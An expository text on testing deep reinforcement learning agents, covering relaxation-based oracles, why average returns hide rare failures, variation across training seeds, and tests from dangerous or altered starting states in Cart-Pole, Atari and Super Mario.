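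Eniser and colleagues look for faults in a policy by comparing how it performs in a state and in an easier version of that state, which they call a relaxation. One policy they tested was a DQN that drives along a two-lane highway. Removing a car from the road ahead makes the state easier, because a driver could always act as if the car were still there. If the DQN gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the crash was avoidable.

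The proof takes one line. Let s be the harder state and t the easier one, and suppose the policy fails more often from t. Then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t)

Suppose a tester observes that a policy does worse from an easier state t than from a state s. The best policy does at least as well from s as the tested policy does, and since t is easier, it does at least as well from t as from s. The tested policy therefore does worse from t than the best policy would, which is the definition of a bug. For example, if the tested policy crashes in 5 percent of runs from s and 20 percent from t, the best possible crash rate from t is at most 5 percent.

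Cart-Pole allows an even simpler comparison. Its track and physics are symmetrical, so the mirror image of any starting state is exactly as hard as the original. If a DQN balances the pole from one start but drops it from the mirror image, the failure was avoidable, and the tester can prove this without another agent.

The method worked well on the highway, where Eniser and colleagues could also compute the right answer. With the environment's random draws fixed, their basic oracle identified about 71 of 80 avoidable failures per run on average. A slower version that considered all possible draws identified about 553 of 589 bugs. Fixing the draws is quicker but can mislead. For example, a driver who stays in lane may be hit by a car that happened to pull out, even though staying in lane was the safer choice overall. Such cases were rare on Lunar Lander, where 98 percent of the avoidable failures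 found with fixed draws were also bugs in the full sense.

The slower version also has a weakness. It estimates each failure rate from 50 runs and compares a state with up to 500 harder ones, stopping as soon as one shows a lower rate. If the true rate is 20 percent everywhere, estimates from 50 runs typically miss it by 5 or 6 percentage points, so at least one of 500 harder states will almost certainly look safer by chance. Eniser and colleagues considered 50 runs reasonable for their tasks and left proper confidence bounds to later work.

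A person also has to supply the relaxations, and some are more certain than others. Less traffic is clearly easier. Eniser and colleagues assumed that smoother ground is easier for a walking robot, which is plausible but less certain, since the same movements may not work on different ground. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to generate such comparisons automatically, but only for classical planning problems, where the rules of the task are written out in full.

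### Which decision was wrong?

All these oracles evaluate a starting state or a whole episode. To repair the agent, a developer also needs to know where it went wrong, which is seldom at the last action before the failure. For example, once a pole has tilted 11 degrees and is falling fast, it may be too late for a push in either direction to save it.

In a deterministic task, there is a precise way to put the question. Call a state lost if no sequence of actions from it avoids failure. Every state that follows a lost state is lost too. An episode that begins in a solvable state and ends in failure must therefore pass from solvable to lost exactly once, and the action at that step is the one that made failure certain. (In Mountain Car, the state has to include the number of steps left.)

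A tester could look for that step by starting an oracle agent from each state along the failed episode. Suppose the pole falls at step 40, and the oracle agent can still save it from the state at step 31 but not from any later one. The fatal action then came at step 31 or later. It could have come later because a better oracle agent might have saved the pole from the state at step 33.

Even the step that makes failure unavoidable may not be the one to correct. A cart can drift towards the edge of its track for a hundred steps, with each push leaving a little less room, before one more push makes going over the edge unavoidable. In a random environment, there may be no single turning point, because several decisions might each raise the lowest achievable risk of failure, say from 2 percent to 10 and then to 40. A DQN's Q-values can't identify the faulty decision on their own, since the agent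 rated the fatal action best. Eniser and colleagues left it to future research to trace a failure to particular combinations of decisions.

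## Why a high average score can hide failures

Researchers usually rate an agent by one number, its average return over a set of episodes. An agent can score close to the maximum and still fail regularly, however the tester defines failure.

The average score estimates the agent's expected return, which is the value the average would approach over many more episodes with the same distribution of starting states. It doesn't show how widely returns vary, which starting states led to low returns, or anything the reward doesn't measure. In Cart-Pole, it also leaves out near misses. Lin and colleagues point out that all passing runs on that task earn the same reward, so a run in which the pole repeatedly swings to 11 degrees counts the same as one in which it hardly moves.

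### Three agents with good averages

He and colleagues first ran each agent for 100 episodes to confirm that it performed well. They then searched for failures by running the fuzzer CureFuzz on each agent five times, for two hours each time. The table gives the results for their three Double DQN agents.

| Task | Average return | Success rate (95% interval) | Failures found per two-hour search |
|---|---|---|---|
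| Cart-Pole | 495.7 out of 500 | 97% (91.6 to 99.0) | 77.4 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | 99% (94.6 to 99.8) | 167.2 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | 93% (86.3 to 96.6) | 1,183.6 |

The Cart-Pole agent's average score was within 1 percent of the 500-point maximum. If the average and the success rate describe the same 100 episodes, the 97 successes account for 48,500 of the 49,570 points. The three failures then share the other 1,070 points, an average of about 357 steps each, and lowered the overall average by only 4.3 points. The overall average's margin of error, ±6.8, would put the shortest of the three runs at around 160 steps. Even if all three had failed at the first step, the overall average would have been 485.

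Very different sets of runs can have the same average score. A hundred runs average 495.7 if 99 last the full 500 steps and one fails at step 70, but also if 57 last the full 500 steps and 43 fail at step 490. An average below 500 shows that at least one run failed, but not how many did. When He and colleagues retrained this agent, its average rose by less than 1 percent, to 500, while the number of failures CureFuzz found fell from 77 to zero.

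On Mountain Car, the one failure in 100 episodes barely changes the average score, because the 200-step cap limits how bad a score can be. Leaving that episode out would change the average from −129.8 to −129.1. If the car was stuck for good, a cap of 10,000 steps would have given that episode a return of −10,000 and lowered the average to about −228. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in agents trained on Mountain Car with caps of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter caps made the average look better and the agents look more alike.

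On Acrobot, a failure is defined as a return below −100, so every failure shows up in the reward. Yet the average return was −81.3, well above the threshold, even though 7 of the 100 episodes failed.

### Why 77 failures is not a failure rate

The failure counts in the last column of the table don't measure how often the agents fail. CureFuzz is a fuzzer, so it may find many failures close together in a region that ordinary episodes rarely enter. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of episodes run. If 3 percent of randomly drawn episodes failed, about 2,600 episodes would produce 77 failures, so the count alone doesn't show that the search found failures unusually fast. The Mountain Car agent had the highest success rate of the three, yet CureFuzz found twice as many failures in it as in the Cart-Pole agent. Part of the reason may be that Mountain Car episodes last about 130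 steps instead of 500, so more of them fit into two hours.

A tester can correct for a guided search if the search's probability of choosing each starting state is known. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, do this with a standard technique called importance sampling:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of c(x) p(x)/q(x) over the n episodes

Here c(x) is 1 if the episode from starting state x failed and 0 if it passed, p(x) is the probability of that start in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability under the search. Suppose the search starts the cart near the edge of the track 20 times as often as ordinary episodes do. Each failure from there then counts as one twentieth of a failure. If 100 of the search's 1,000 episodes fail, all from such starts, the raw failure rate is 10 percent, but the estimated rate in ordinary use is 0.5 percent.

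The estimate is right on average as long as the search has some chance of choosing each start that can lead to failure. To decide where to search, Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. With a simulated humanoid robot, they needed about 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 percent reliability, while random testing needed about 510,000. The same correction would be hard to apply to a fuzzer's results because the fuzzer's chance of generating a particular start depends on all the tests it ran before.

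### Rare failures

Random testing gives an honest failure rate, but a short test can easily miss rare failures. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent episode, the chance that n episodes all pass is

(1 − p)^n

The PPO agent that Lin and colleagues tested on Cart-Pole failed in 0.226 percent of random episodes. A tester who ran it for 100 random episodes would see no failures about 80 percent of the time. The problem wouldn't be visible in the average score either, since failures at this rate can lower it by at most 1.13 points out of 500.

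| Failure rate | Chance that 100 episodes all pass | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.226% (Lin and colleagues) | 80% | about 1,320 |
| 1 in 110,000 (Uesato and colleagues) | 99.9% | about 330,000 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of an agent that has passed every test. The limit is the value of p at which an agent would have a 5 percent chance of passing all n episodes. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean episodes, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. After 1,000, the limit is about 0.3 percent.

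These limits apply only to the distribution of starting states the tester sampled from. The agent that Lin and colleagues tested might fail more or less often from Gymnasium's narrower range of starts. If the agent and environment are both deterministic, repeating a start produces the same episode, so the tester has to draw a new start each time.

The last row of the table comes from the humanoid robot, whose task was to stand without falling. Uesato and colleagues trained five agents, and the median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. For a 95 percent chance of finding even one failure, random testing would have needed more episodes than the agent's training did. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 agents saved at different points in training. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tests could not distinguish between those 36. The guided method quickly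 found failures in the weaker agents, and the agent it selected was over three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick.

Physical systems need much more testing. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying. By the 3/n rule, 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million accident-free miles.

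### Harm that the reward does not register

Running more episodes helps find rare failures, unless the reward leaves out the harm. In that case, extra episodes only make the average a more precise estimate of a quantity that doesn't measure the harm.

In the stop-sign example of Zolfagharian and colleagues, a penalty for crashing may not be enough to make stopping the higher-scoring policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ignoring a stop sign saves time worth 1 point but causes a crash once in 1,000 times, and that each crash carries a penalty of 500 points. Ignoring the sign then gains half a point on average. A car that ignores every sign therefore has a higher expected return than one that stops, and a tester who compares averages will prefer it. The penalty has to exceed 1,000 points before stopping has the higher expected return.

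Suppose the designers raise the penalty to 100,000 points. Expected return now strongly favours stopping, but the larger penalty does not make crashes any more common in the tests. A tester who runs 100 episodes with one stop sign each has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no crash, and if there is none, the car that ignores the signs still gets the higher average.

Checking the requirement separately in every episode is more reliable. A tester can record whether the car stopped at each sign, which reveals the fault on the first day even if there is no crash for a year. In Cart-Pole, the tester would record whether the cart left the track. However, separate checks only cover requirements that someone has thought to write down.

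Delta's test for optimality faults can't detect such harm either, because it compares only rewards. If the challenger learned to ignore stop signs, Delta would report the careful driver as faulty. He and colleagues treat reward design as a separate research problem. They suggest that developers add any further concern to the reward and run Delta again, which works only if they give it enough weight.

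### Differences between training runs

Two DQNs trained with the same code and settings can behave very differently. The random seed determines the network's initial weights, the random actions the agent tries and the batches it draws from the replay buffer. Small differences early in training also change what data the agent collects later. An average over several training runs describes the training algorithm, and it may not match the performance of any individual agent.

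In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used TRPO, a policy-gradient method, to train ten agents to control a simulated running robot. They changed only the random seed between agents, then split the agents at random into two groups of five. The difference between the groups' average learning curves was statistically significant, as if two different algorithms had produced them. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

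Patterson and colleagues found similar problems with DQNs. They trained 1,000 of them on Mountain Car with a longer episode cap than Gymnasium's. The average final return was about −425, but the most common result was about −450, and a smaller group of agents scored about −250. On PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5 percent of DQN training runs went very badly. The formula for clean episodes also applies here, so the chance that ten training runs include no such result is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Patterson and colleagues found that 20 runs were enough to show the variation in their example, but 20 runs would still include no bad one about 36 percent of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

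Rare disasters of this kind occurred on nearly every task tested. On Lunar Lander, some DQNs flew away from the landing site and kept losing points until the time cap ended the episode. On Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode.

Researchers disagree about how to report such results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, and the analysis suggested that one published ranking of two algorithms was reversed. Reliable comparisons using the usual median score took 50 to 100 runs, which few projects can carry out. They therefore recommended the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and gives a steadier figure from a few runs.

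Patterson and colleagues object that the interquartile mean can hide an algorithm's shortcomings because it drops the worst quarter of agents. If 5 percent of DQNs learn to jump off a cliff, all of them are in that quarter, and the interquartile mean is the same as if they had been mediocre. Patterson and colleagues consider the measure more useful for combining results from many tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate. Their objection seems decisive for safety testing. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which does show the failures.

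The usual error bars don't solve the problem. A confidence interval for the average measures how precisely the average is known, so it shrinks as researchers add runs, even if the agents remain just as varied. The standard deviation doesn't shrink in this way, but it can still mislead. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times to swing up a pendulum. About 30 percent of the runs failed, and all of these were more than one standard deviation from the average. For example, suppose 70 agents score 800 and 30 score zero. The average is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, which gives a range from 193 to 927. That range excludes every failed agent and extends above the highest score any agent achieved.

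Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles instead. They did this for 100 runs each of DQN and a successor, Rainbow, on five Atari games. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three percentiles near the end of training averaged 8, 21 and 32 for DQN, and 61, 72 and 82 for Rainbow. Rainbow's weak runs beat DQN's strong ones, but the gap between its own weak and strong runs was nearly as wide as DQN's. However, *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) found that training more on stored transitions at each step made the runs more alike and improved the worst ones.

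Variation between training runs matters a great deal to someone who relies on a published average and then trains a new agent, but less to someone who can directly test the agent they will use. It also limits what fault-finding studies can show. He and colleagues repeated their fuzzing five times on the same agent for each task, so the margin of ±10 on their 77 Cart-Pole failures measures variation between searches of that agent. Another Double DQN trained with the same settings might have had no failures, or thousands.

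Choosing the best of several agents can also hide failures. Suppose a team trains ten agents that each fail in 1 percent of episodes, and tests each one 100 times. There is a 99 percent chance that at least one agent will have a clean record, and the team may well select that agent and report its perfect score. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates inflates a DQN's Q-values in the same way. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) recommends correcting for this effect, for example by testing the selected agent again on new episodes.

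A single trained agent's scores can vary so much that its average describes almost none of its games. In one experiment, trained actor-critic agents of a type called A2C played the Atari game Q\*bert, and their scores fell into two clusters. The average of 2,425 lay between the clusters and was among the rarest results.

### When an average is enough

The average is a good measure when failures do little harm. If a simulated pole falls over, the agent loses only the reward for the steps the pole would have stayed up, and the return already accounts for that. Uesato and colleagues note that the average also converges quickly when returns can't vary much. Patterson and colleagues accept the average for tasks where most of the variation comes from randomness in the environment. A researcher who wants to know whether Double DQN learns Cart-Pole better than DQN has little reason to worry about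 one fall in 400 episodes.

How much a failure can cost before the average becomes inadequate depends on the failure rate. Suppose each successful episode is worth 1 unit and each failure costs C units. Using the agent is worthwhile on average if

C < (1 − p)/p

For the PPO agent that failed in 0.226 percent of episodes, C can be as high as about 441. For Delta's Cart-Pole agent, a failure rate of 3 percent limits C to about 32. But the 95 percent interval for that rate extends to 8.4 percent, which would lower the limit to about 11. The agent's average return of 495.7 doesn't show which limit applies.

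Testers should therefore report the number of failures and the number of episodes beside the average, with an interval for the failure rate. They should also explain how they chose the starting states. If an agent had no failures in n episodes, they can give 3/n as the upper limit for its failure rate. They should count violations of each safety requirement separately from the reward, and report the lowest returns and the episode cap. To draw conclusions about a training method, they should also report how many agents they trained, how the worst ones performed and how they chose the agent they tested.

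With only a few training runs, percentiles are unreliable, since the 5th percentile of ten agents is close to the worst agent's score. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which cover a chosen share of the agents an algorithm might produce and widen when there are few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood find these harder to interpret and prefer plain percentiles, but their experiments had 100 runs per task.

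As Clary and colleagues point out, training that many agents takes far more computation than running a finished one for more episodes. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured on Cart-Pole, the 1,320 episodes needed for a 95 percent chance of catching their agent's failures would take about 40 seconds.

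## Tests that start from dangerous or unfamiliar states

Running more test episodes gives a more precise failure rate, but only for the starting states the tester uses, which are usually the ones used in training. In Cart-Pole, the pole starts almost upright in both training and testing. A good DQN keeps it there, so 100 full-length episodes contain 50,000 states in which the pole is nearly vertical. If the network would push the wrong way at a tilt of 8 degrees, the test would probably never reveal it. As an agent improves, its test episodes tend to cover a narrower range of states.

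In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sort the states of a task by how an agent can reach them. On-policy states are those the agent has more than some small probability of reaching when it follows its own policy from a normal start. Off-policy states are those it rarely or never reaches this way, but that a different policy could reach from the same start. Unreachable states are valid states of the task that no policy can reach from a normal start, such as a board game position with one extra piece already in place before the first move. An ordinary evaluation covers only on-policy states, and Witty and colleagues consider success there the weakest form of generalisation.

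### Memorised action sequences

On-policy testing is least informative when nothing in the task is random. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and the Arcade Learning Environment, which researchers use to run its games, originally started each game in the same state every time. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with a program called the Brute. It records the action sequences it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better sequence. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, compared with 3,501 for a DQN, and 1,432 on Space Invaders, compared with 673. It did much worse than the DQN on the other three games in the comparison, but in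 an earlier study with a different protocol it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" to stop agents from profiting by memorisation. At each step, the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence that switches action 20 times then has about a 0.3 percent chance of running without a delay. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, while the DQN's averages hardly changed, at 3,123 and 687.

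Machado and colleagues repeated the whole experiment, so the second set of DQNs had sticky actions during training as well. The scores show that a DQN can learn to cope with delays, but one trained without them might still fail if they began afterwards. The result is sometimes taken to mean that DQNs don't memorise, which therefore goes a little too far.

Varying only the start of the game is a weaker safeguard. DeepMind's testers began each game with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing, and other researchers started agents from positions that human players had reached. In both cases the game is deterministic after the first state, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. The idle steps have no effect in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Scores from human starting positions are also hard to compare, because an agent that takes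 over late in a game of Pong can no longer win by the full 21 points.

### Searching for dangerous states

Tappler and colleagues look for states in which a wrong action would be fatal and test the agent there. They find these states with a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions until it fails, then backs up and tries a different action.

Suppose the search is balancing the pole in Cart-Pole and always tries pushing left first. The pole falls at step 9. The search returns to the state before that, tries pushing right, and the pole falls again. It keeps backing up until it reaches the state at step 5, where pushing right saves the pole. It then continues until it completes the task. The successful path, without the abandoned branches, is called the reference trace. The state at step 5 is a boundary state, which means that the agent can still avoid failure from it, but one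 of the available actions can lead to a state where failure is certain. Because the outcome of an action can be random, the search tries each action several times in each state.

The safety tests replay the actions of the reference trace up to a chosen point and then hand control to the agent for 40 steps. A test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state in that time. Tappler and colleagues took their rules for choosing the points, known as adequacy criteria, from conventional software testing:

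- The simple suite has one test for each boundary state. It is based on boundary value testing, in which a tester who knows that a program accepts numbers up to 100 will try 100 itself.
- The interval suite adds starts a few steps before and after each boundary state on the reference trace.
- The action-coverage suite tries every sequence of k actions just before each boundary state.

None of the suites starts the agent in a state where failure is already certain, since the result would reveal nothing about the agent.

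The agents were Double DQNs that had learned to play the first level of Super Mario Bros. from screen images. They earned up to 5 points per step for moving right, lost points for taking time, and lost 25 points for dying. One agent could only run fast and jump to the right. The "basic" agent could also run slowly in either direction. A third, called "right-complex", could not run left but could press up and down, and had the most actions. Each trained for 80,000 episodes, twice the number recommended in the tutorial the code is based on.

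All three agents had safety violations in every suite. In the simple suite, the right-complex agent failed about 38 percent of the time and the two-move agent 10 percent. The right-complex agent passed the simple suite at two boundary states but failed around them in the interval suite. On the game's second level, all three agents did considerably worse. Even the two-move agent, again the safest, failed almost every time from several of the boundary states.

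The comparison between agents may be slightly unfair. The search used only the two-move agent's actions, so it led to states that this agent could have reached in training through its usual play. The other agents may have had less experience of reaching a gap at full speed. The 38 percent, like a fuzzer's failure counts, does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary play.

Tappler and colleagues also checked whether agents with higher rewards were safer. Across all agents, test suites and four stages of training, the correlation between failure frequency and average reward was −0.7, so a linear relationship accounts for only about half of the variation. Some of the correlation arises because they measured both quantities in the same tests, where an agent that dies loses points and its run ends. Among the agents with little training, the safest one earned the lowest reward.

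### Comparing the agent with evolved action sequences

The same framework includes performance tests, which measure how well the agent does from a wide variety of states produced by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with the reference trace and creates 50 new action sequences per generation for 50 generations, mostly by inserting, removing, changing or appending actions. About a quarter of the time, it joins parts of two earlier sequences instead. A sequence is more likely to be used to create new ones if it visits new states, earns rewards and wastes little time, with new states weighted most heavily. The best sequence of each generation becomes a "fuzz trace".

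A test replays the first 20 steps of a randomly chosen fuzz trace and then hands control to the agent. It compares the agent's total reward with the total the fuzz trace earns when run to its end. The tester repeats this after 40 steps, 60 steps and so on. From the early states of the first level, only the two-move agent trained for the full 80,000 episodes did better than the fuzz traces. None of the agents trained for 20,000 episodes came close to the fuzz traces.

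A fuzz trace is a fixed list of actions, much like the sequences that the Brute memorises. It makes a good benchmark, though it would be useless as a policy in an unpredictable game. If following a trace earns more on average than the agent does from the same state, the agent's policy can't be optimal. But an agent that beats the fuzz traces may still be far from optimal.

Zolfagharian and colleagues raise several objections to this approach. The most serious is that it depends on a single reference trace, which may be hard to find and reveals only the hazards along its own route. This objection seems sound. In Super Mario Bros. the route always leads right, so a hazard that the basic agent meets after turning back may never appear in the tests. Several reference traces would reduce the problem, and Tappler and colleagues mention that human demonstrations could supply starting traces for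 the genetic algorithm.

Zolfagharian and colleagues also object that repeatedly trying every action from every state on the path takes a lot of computation, and more as the number of actions grows. The search itself was quick, but it used only two actions. The objection applies more strongly to the action-coverage suite. For the right-complex agent on the second level, the suite with k = 2 did not finish in time for the paper's submission.

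Their remaining objection, that the method works only for agents with random policies, looks mistaken. Tappler and colleagues define a policy as a rule that assigns one action to each state, and their tests don't require the agent to act at random. They repeat each test because the outcome can vary, and repetition is necessary even for a deterministic agent if the environment is random.

### Small changes to a familiar game

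Witty and colleagues tested an agent in states that were unfamiliar but not especially dangerous. They used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid, avoids five enemies, and earns points the first time it crosses each line segment. They rebuilt the game so they could change the board directly, and trained a Double DQN with a dueling network on the normal version.

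In one example, the researchers filled in a single segment before the game began. This put the agent slightly closer to completing the level than usual, but it earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. The agent generally did badly when they filled in one to four segments or moved the player to a random position. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed a single segment.

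Witty and colleagues checked whether the altered games were simply harder by training a new agent on each one. The new agents earned 77 percent of the normal reward with filled segments and 90 percent with random positions, so most of the original agent's losses there were avoidable. But even an agent trained without enemies earned only 14 percent of the normal reward, so a low score on that version is only weak evidence about the original agent.

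In other tests, the agent started from off-policy states. It took over from a human player or another trained agent, or continued after 10 or 20 random actions of its own. Its reward generally fell less in these tests than on the altered boards. In both kinds of test, it overestimated how much reward it would collect, although its estimates were roughly right in the normal game. An agent that had begun each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much when taking over from a human player and on the altered boards.

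Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used the alternative modes that many Atari games already included for human players, instead of designing their own changes. They trained DQNs on the default mode of each of four games for 50 million frames and tested them on other modes. They also trained DQNs from scratch on each of those other modes for the same number of frames. The table gives averages over five training runs.

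| Game and change | Default mode | Same agents in the new mode | Agents that trained in the new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: faster and heavier traffic, with buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero: the game starts at level 5 | 9,034.4 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
| Breakout: the bricks are invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 |

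The last column shows how much of each drop comes from the difficulty of the new mode. On Space Invaders, agents trained with moving shields had no trouble with them, so the transferred agents' drop from 698.8 to 258.9 reflects a failure to generalise. The cause is less clear on Hero, because the agents had reached at most level 4 in training and level 5 was hard even for agents trained on it. Heavy traffic in Freeway was also hard to learn, but the transferred agents scored only 0.2 there, while a policy that repeats the same action at every step scores about 5 points.

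Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agents during training, every 500,000 frames. In the heavy-traffic modes of Freeway, scores rose at first and then fell, even as the agents kept improving in the default mode. Choosing the agent with the highest default score would therefore have meant choosing one that handled heavier traffic worse. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of repeated check to more algorithms, testing ten agents each of A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN on altered versions of Breakout after every million training steps.

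### Failing at easier games

A lower score in a harder game is ambiguous, since a person might do worse too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the game's memory while it runs. They tested DQN, three of its variants, PPO and IMPALA (an actor-critic method for training on many machines at once) on 17 games with 32 changes. The agents had trained only on the original games, with sticky actions. The table shows the interquartile mean of their scores before and after some of the changes.

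| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: the ice blocks are aligned and do not move | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
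| Space Invaders: the shields are one pixel further right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Star Gunner: the flying enemies do not move | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Pong is the clearest example of what can go wrong. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its position indicates the ball's height. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that agents learn to rely on the paddle. When the paddle stops moving, the agent misses the ball, although the ball is still visible and behaves as before. Ordinary games would not reveal this, however many were played, because the paddle and ball are almost always at matching heights in them.

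The DQN's score almost quadrupled when the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving. In Space Invaders, shifting the shields by one pixel hurt DQN badly but made little difference to PPO. Colour changes had little effect on agents that received the positions of objects instead of raw pixels, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt them.

To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited more than 120 people to play 15 of the games with one change each. Players improved on 13 of the games but did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. Every player tried the altered game last, after about half an hour on the original, so practice may explain part of their improvement, though it can't explain why the agents collapsed.

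Some of the drops in score reflect the reward more than the agent's ability to cope with change. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue her child but also earns points for punching monkeys, and the researchers observed that agents preferred fighting to rescuing. When the monkeys are removed, that strategy earns nothing, which exposes that the agents had learned to pursue points rather than the rescue.

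Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAXtari* that altering a game can change its objective, difficulty or best policy, which makes it unclear what a lower score means. They recommend reporting separately on visual changes, changes to the game's dynamics, changes to the reward, simplifications and harder variants. Their software rewrites Atari games from scratch, which allows changes that HackAtari can't make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They tested PPO agents rather than DQNs. After training on 15 of the rewritten games, the agents did worse on most altered versions, including simplified ones.

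### Do failures in unvisited states matter?

A natural objection to all these tests is that a failure in a state the agent never visits does no harm. If a DQN always jumps well before a gap, what it would do at the edge makes no practical difference.

The objection is correct for an agent that will operate in exactly the conditions of its evaluation. The chance that an episode ends in failure by way of a particular dangerous state is

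d × f

where d is the chance that the episode reaches the state and f is the chance that the agent fails from there. Suppose, with an invented d, that an agent reaches a boundary state in one of 1,000 episodes and then fails 38 percent of the time. It will fail this way about once in 2,600 episodes. An ordinary evaluation measures the product directly, and if the product is low enough, a high f alone is no reason to reject the agent.

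However, d depends on the environment as well as the agent. If a worn motor or a slippery surface brings the same agent to the boundary state in one of ten episodes, it will fail in about one of 26, although its policy hasn't changed. The earlier evaluation doesn't predict this increase, because it measured only the product under the old conditions. Witty and colleagues argue that real tasks have so many possible states that an agent is likely to meet new ones in use. Their example is a self-driving car that trained on ordinary roads and then has to drive on a newly paved one.

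This reply justifies testing only the states that the agent could plausibly meet. Witty and colleagues recommend choosing changes according to how the real environment is expected to vary. By that standard, a cart that starts off-centre is a better test for most purposes than a boxer who changes colour, unless the real agent has a camera and the lighting changes. An implausible change can still be useful if it shows what the agent relies on. For example, testing a Pong agent against a motionless opponent can show that it watches the opponent's paddle, which matters to anyone who plans to use it against a new opponent, even if they don't need it to beat a motionless one.

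A tester often can't estimate d, because it depends on where and how others will use the agent. The tester can still report f for each dangerous state, as Tappler and colleagues did for the boundary states of the right-complex agent. The operator can then check how often those states occur in practice, or keep the agent away from the worst of them.

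## Searching for faults with the agent's own Q-values

Tappler and colleagues found dangerous states by trying actions in the environment. STARLA, the method of Zolfagharian and colleagues, instead uses a DQN agent's Q-values to identify similar states, predict which episodes will end badly, and find episodes in which the agent barely prefers one action to another. A genetic algorithm then builds new episodes that are predicted to be faulty. An episode is faulty if it reaches an unsafe state, such as when the cart leaves its track in Cart-Pole or the car crosses the left border in Mountain Car.

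### Grouping states by Q-value

The Cart-Pole episodes that the researchers collected contained about 250,000 different states, and the Mountain Car episodes about 270,000. A program can't learn much from states that it sees only once, so STARLA first groups them. This is called state abstraction, and each group is an abstract state. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same abstract state if, for every action a,

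⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and d is the width of the buckets into which the Q-values fall.

With d = 1, a Cart-Pole state with Q-values of 7.3 for left and 6.8 for right falls into buckets 8 and 7. A state with values of 7.9 and 6.1 falls into the same buckets, so the two count as the same state, although the agent prefers left by 0.5 points in the first and 1.8 in the second. A state with values of 7.3 and 7.1 falls into buckets 8 and 8, so it counts as different from the first, although only the value for right has changed, by 0.3.

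Fixed buckets ensure that the states divide into separate groups. Treating two states as alike whenever their values differ by less than 1 wouldn't ensure this, since 6.6 would be like 7.3 and 7.3 like 8.0, but 6.6 would not be like 8.0. Zolfagharian and colleagues also considered grouping states by the agent's preferred action alone, but rejected this as too coarse. In Cart-Pole it would leave only two groups.

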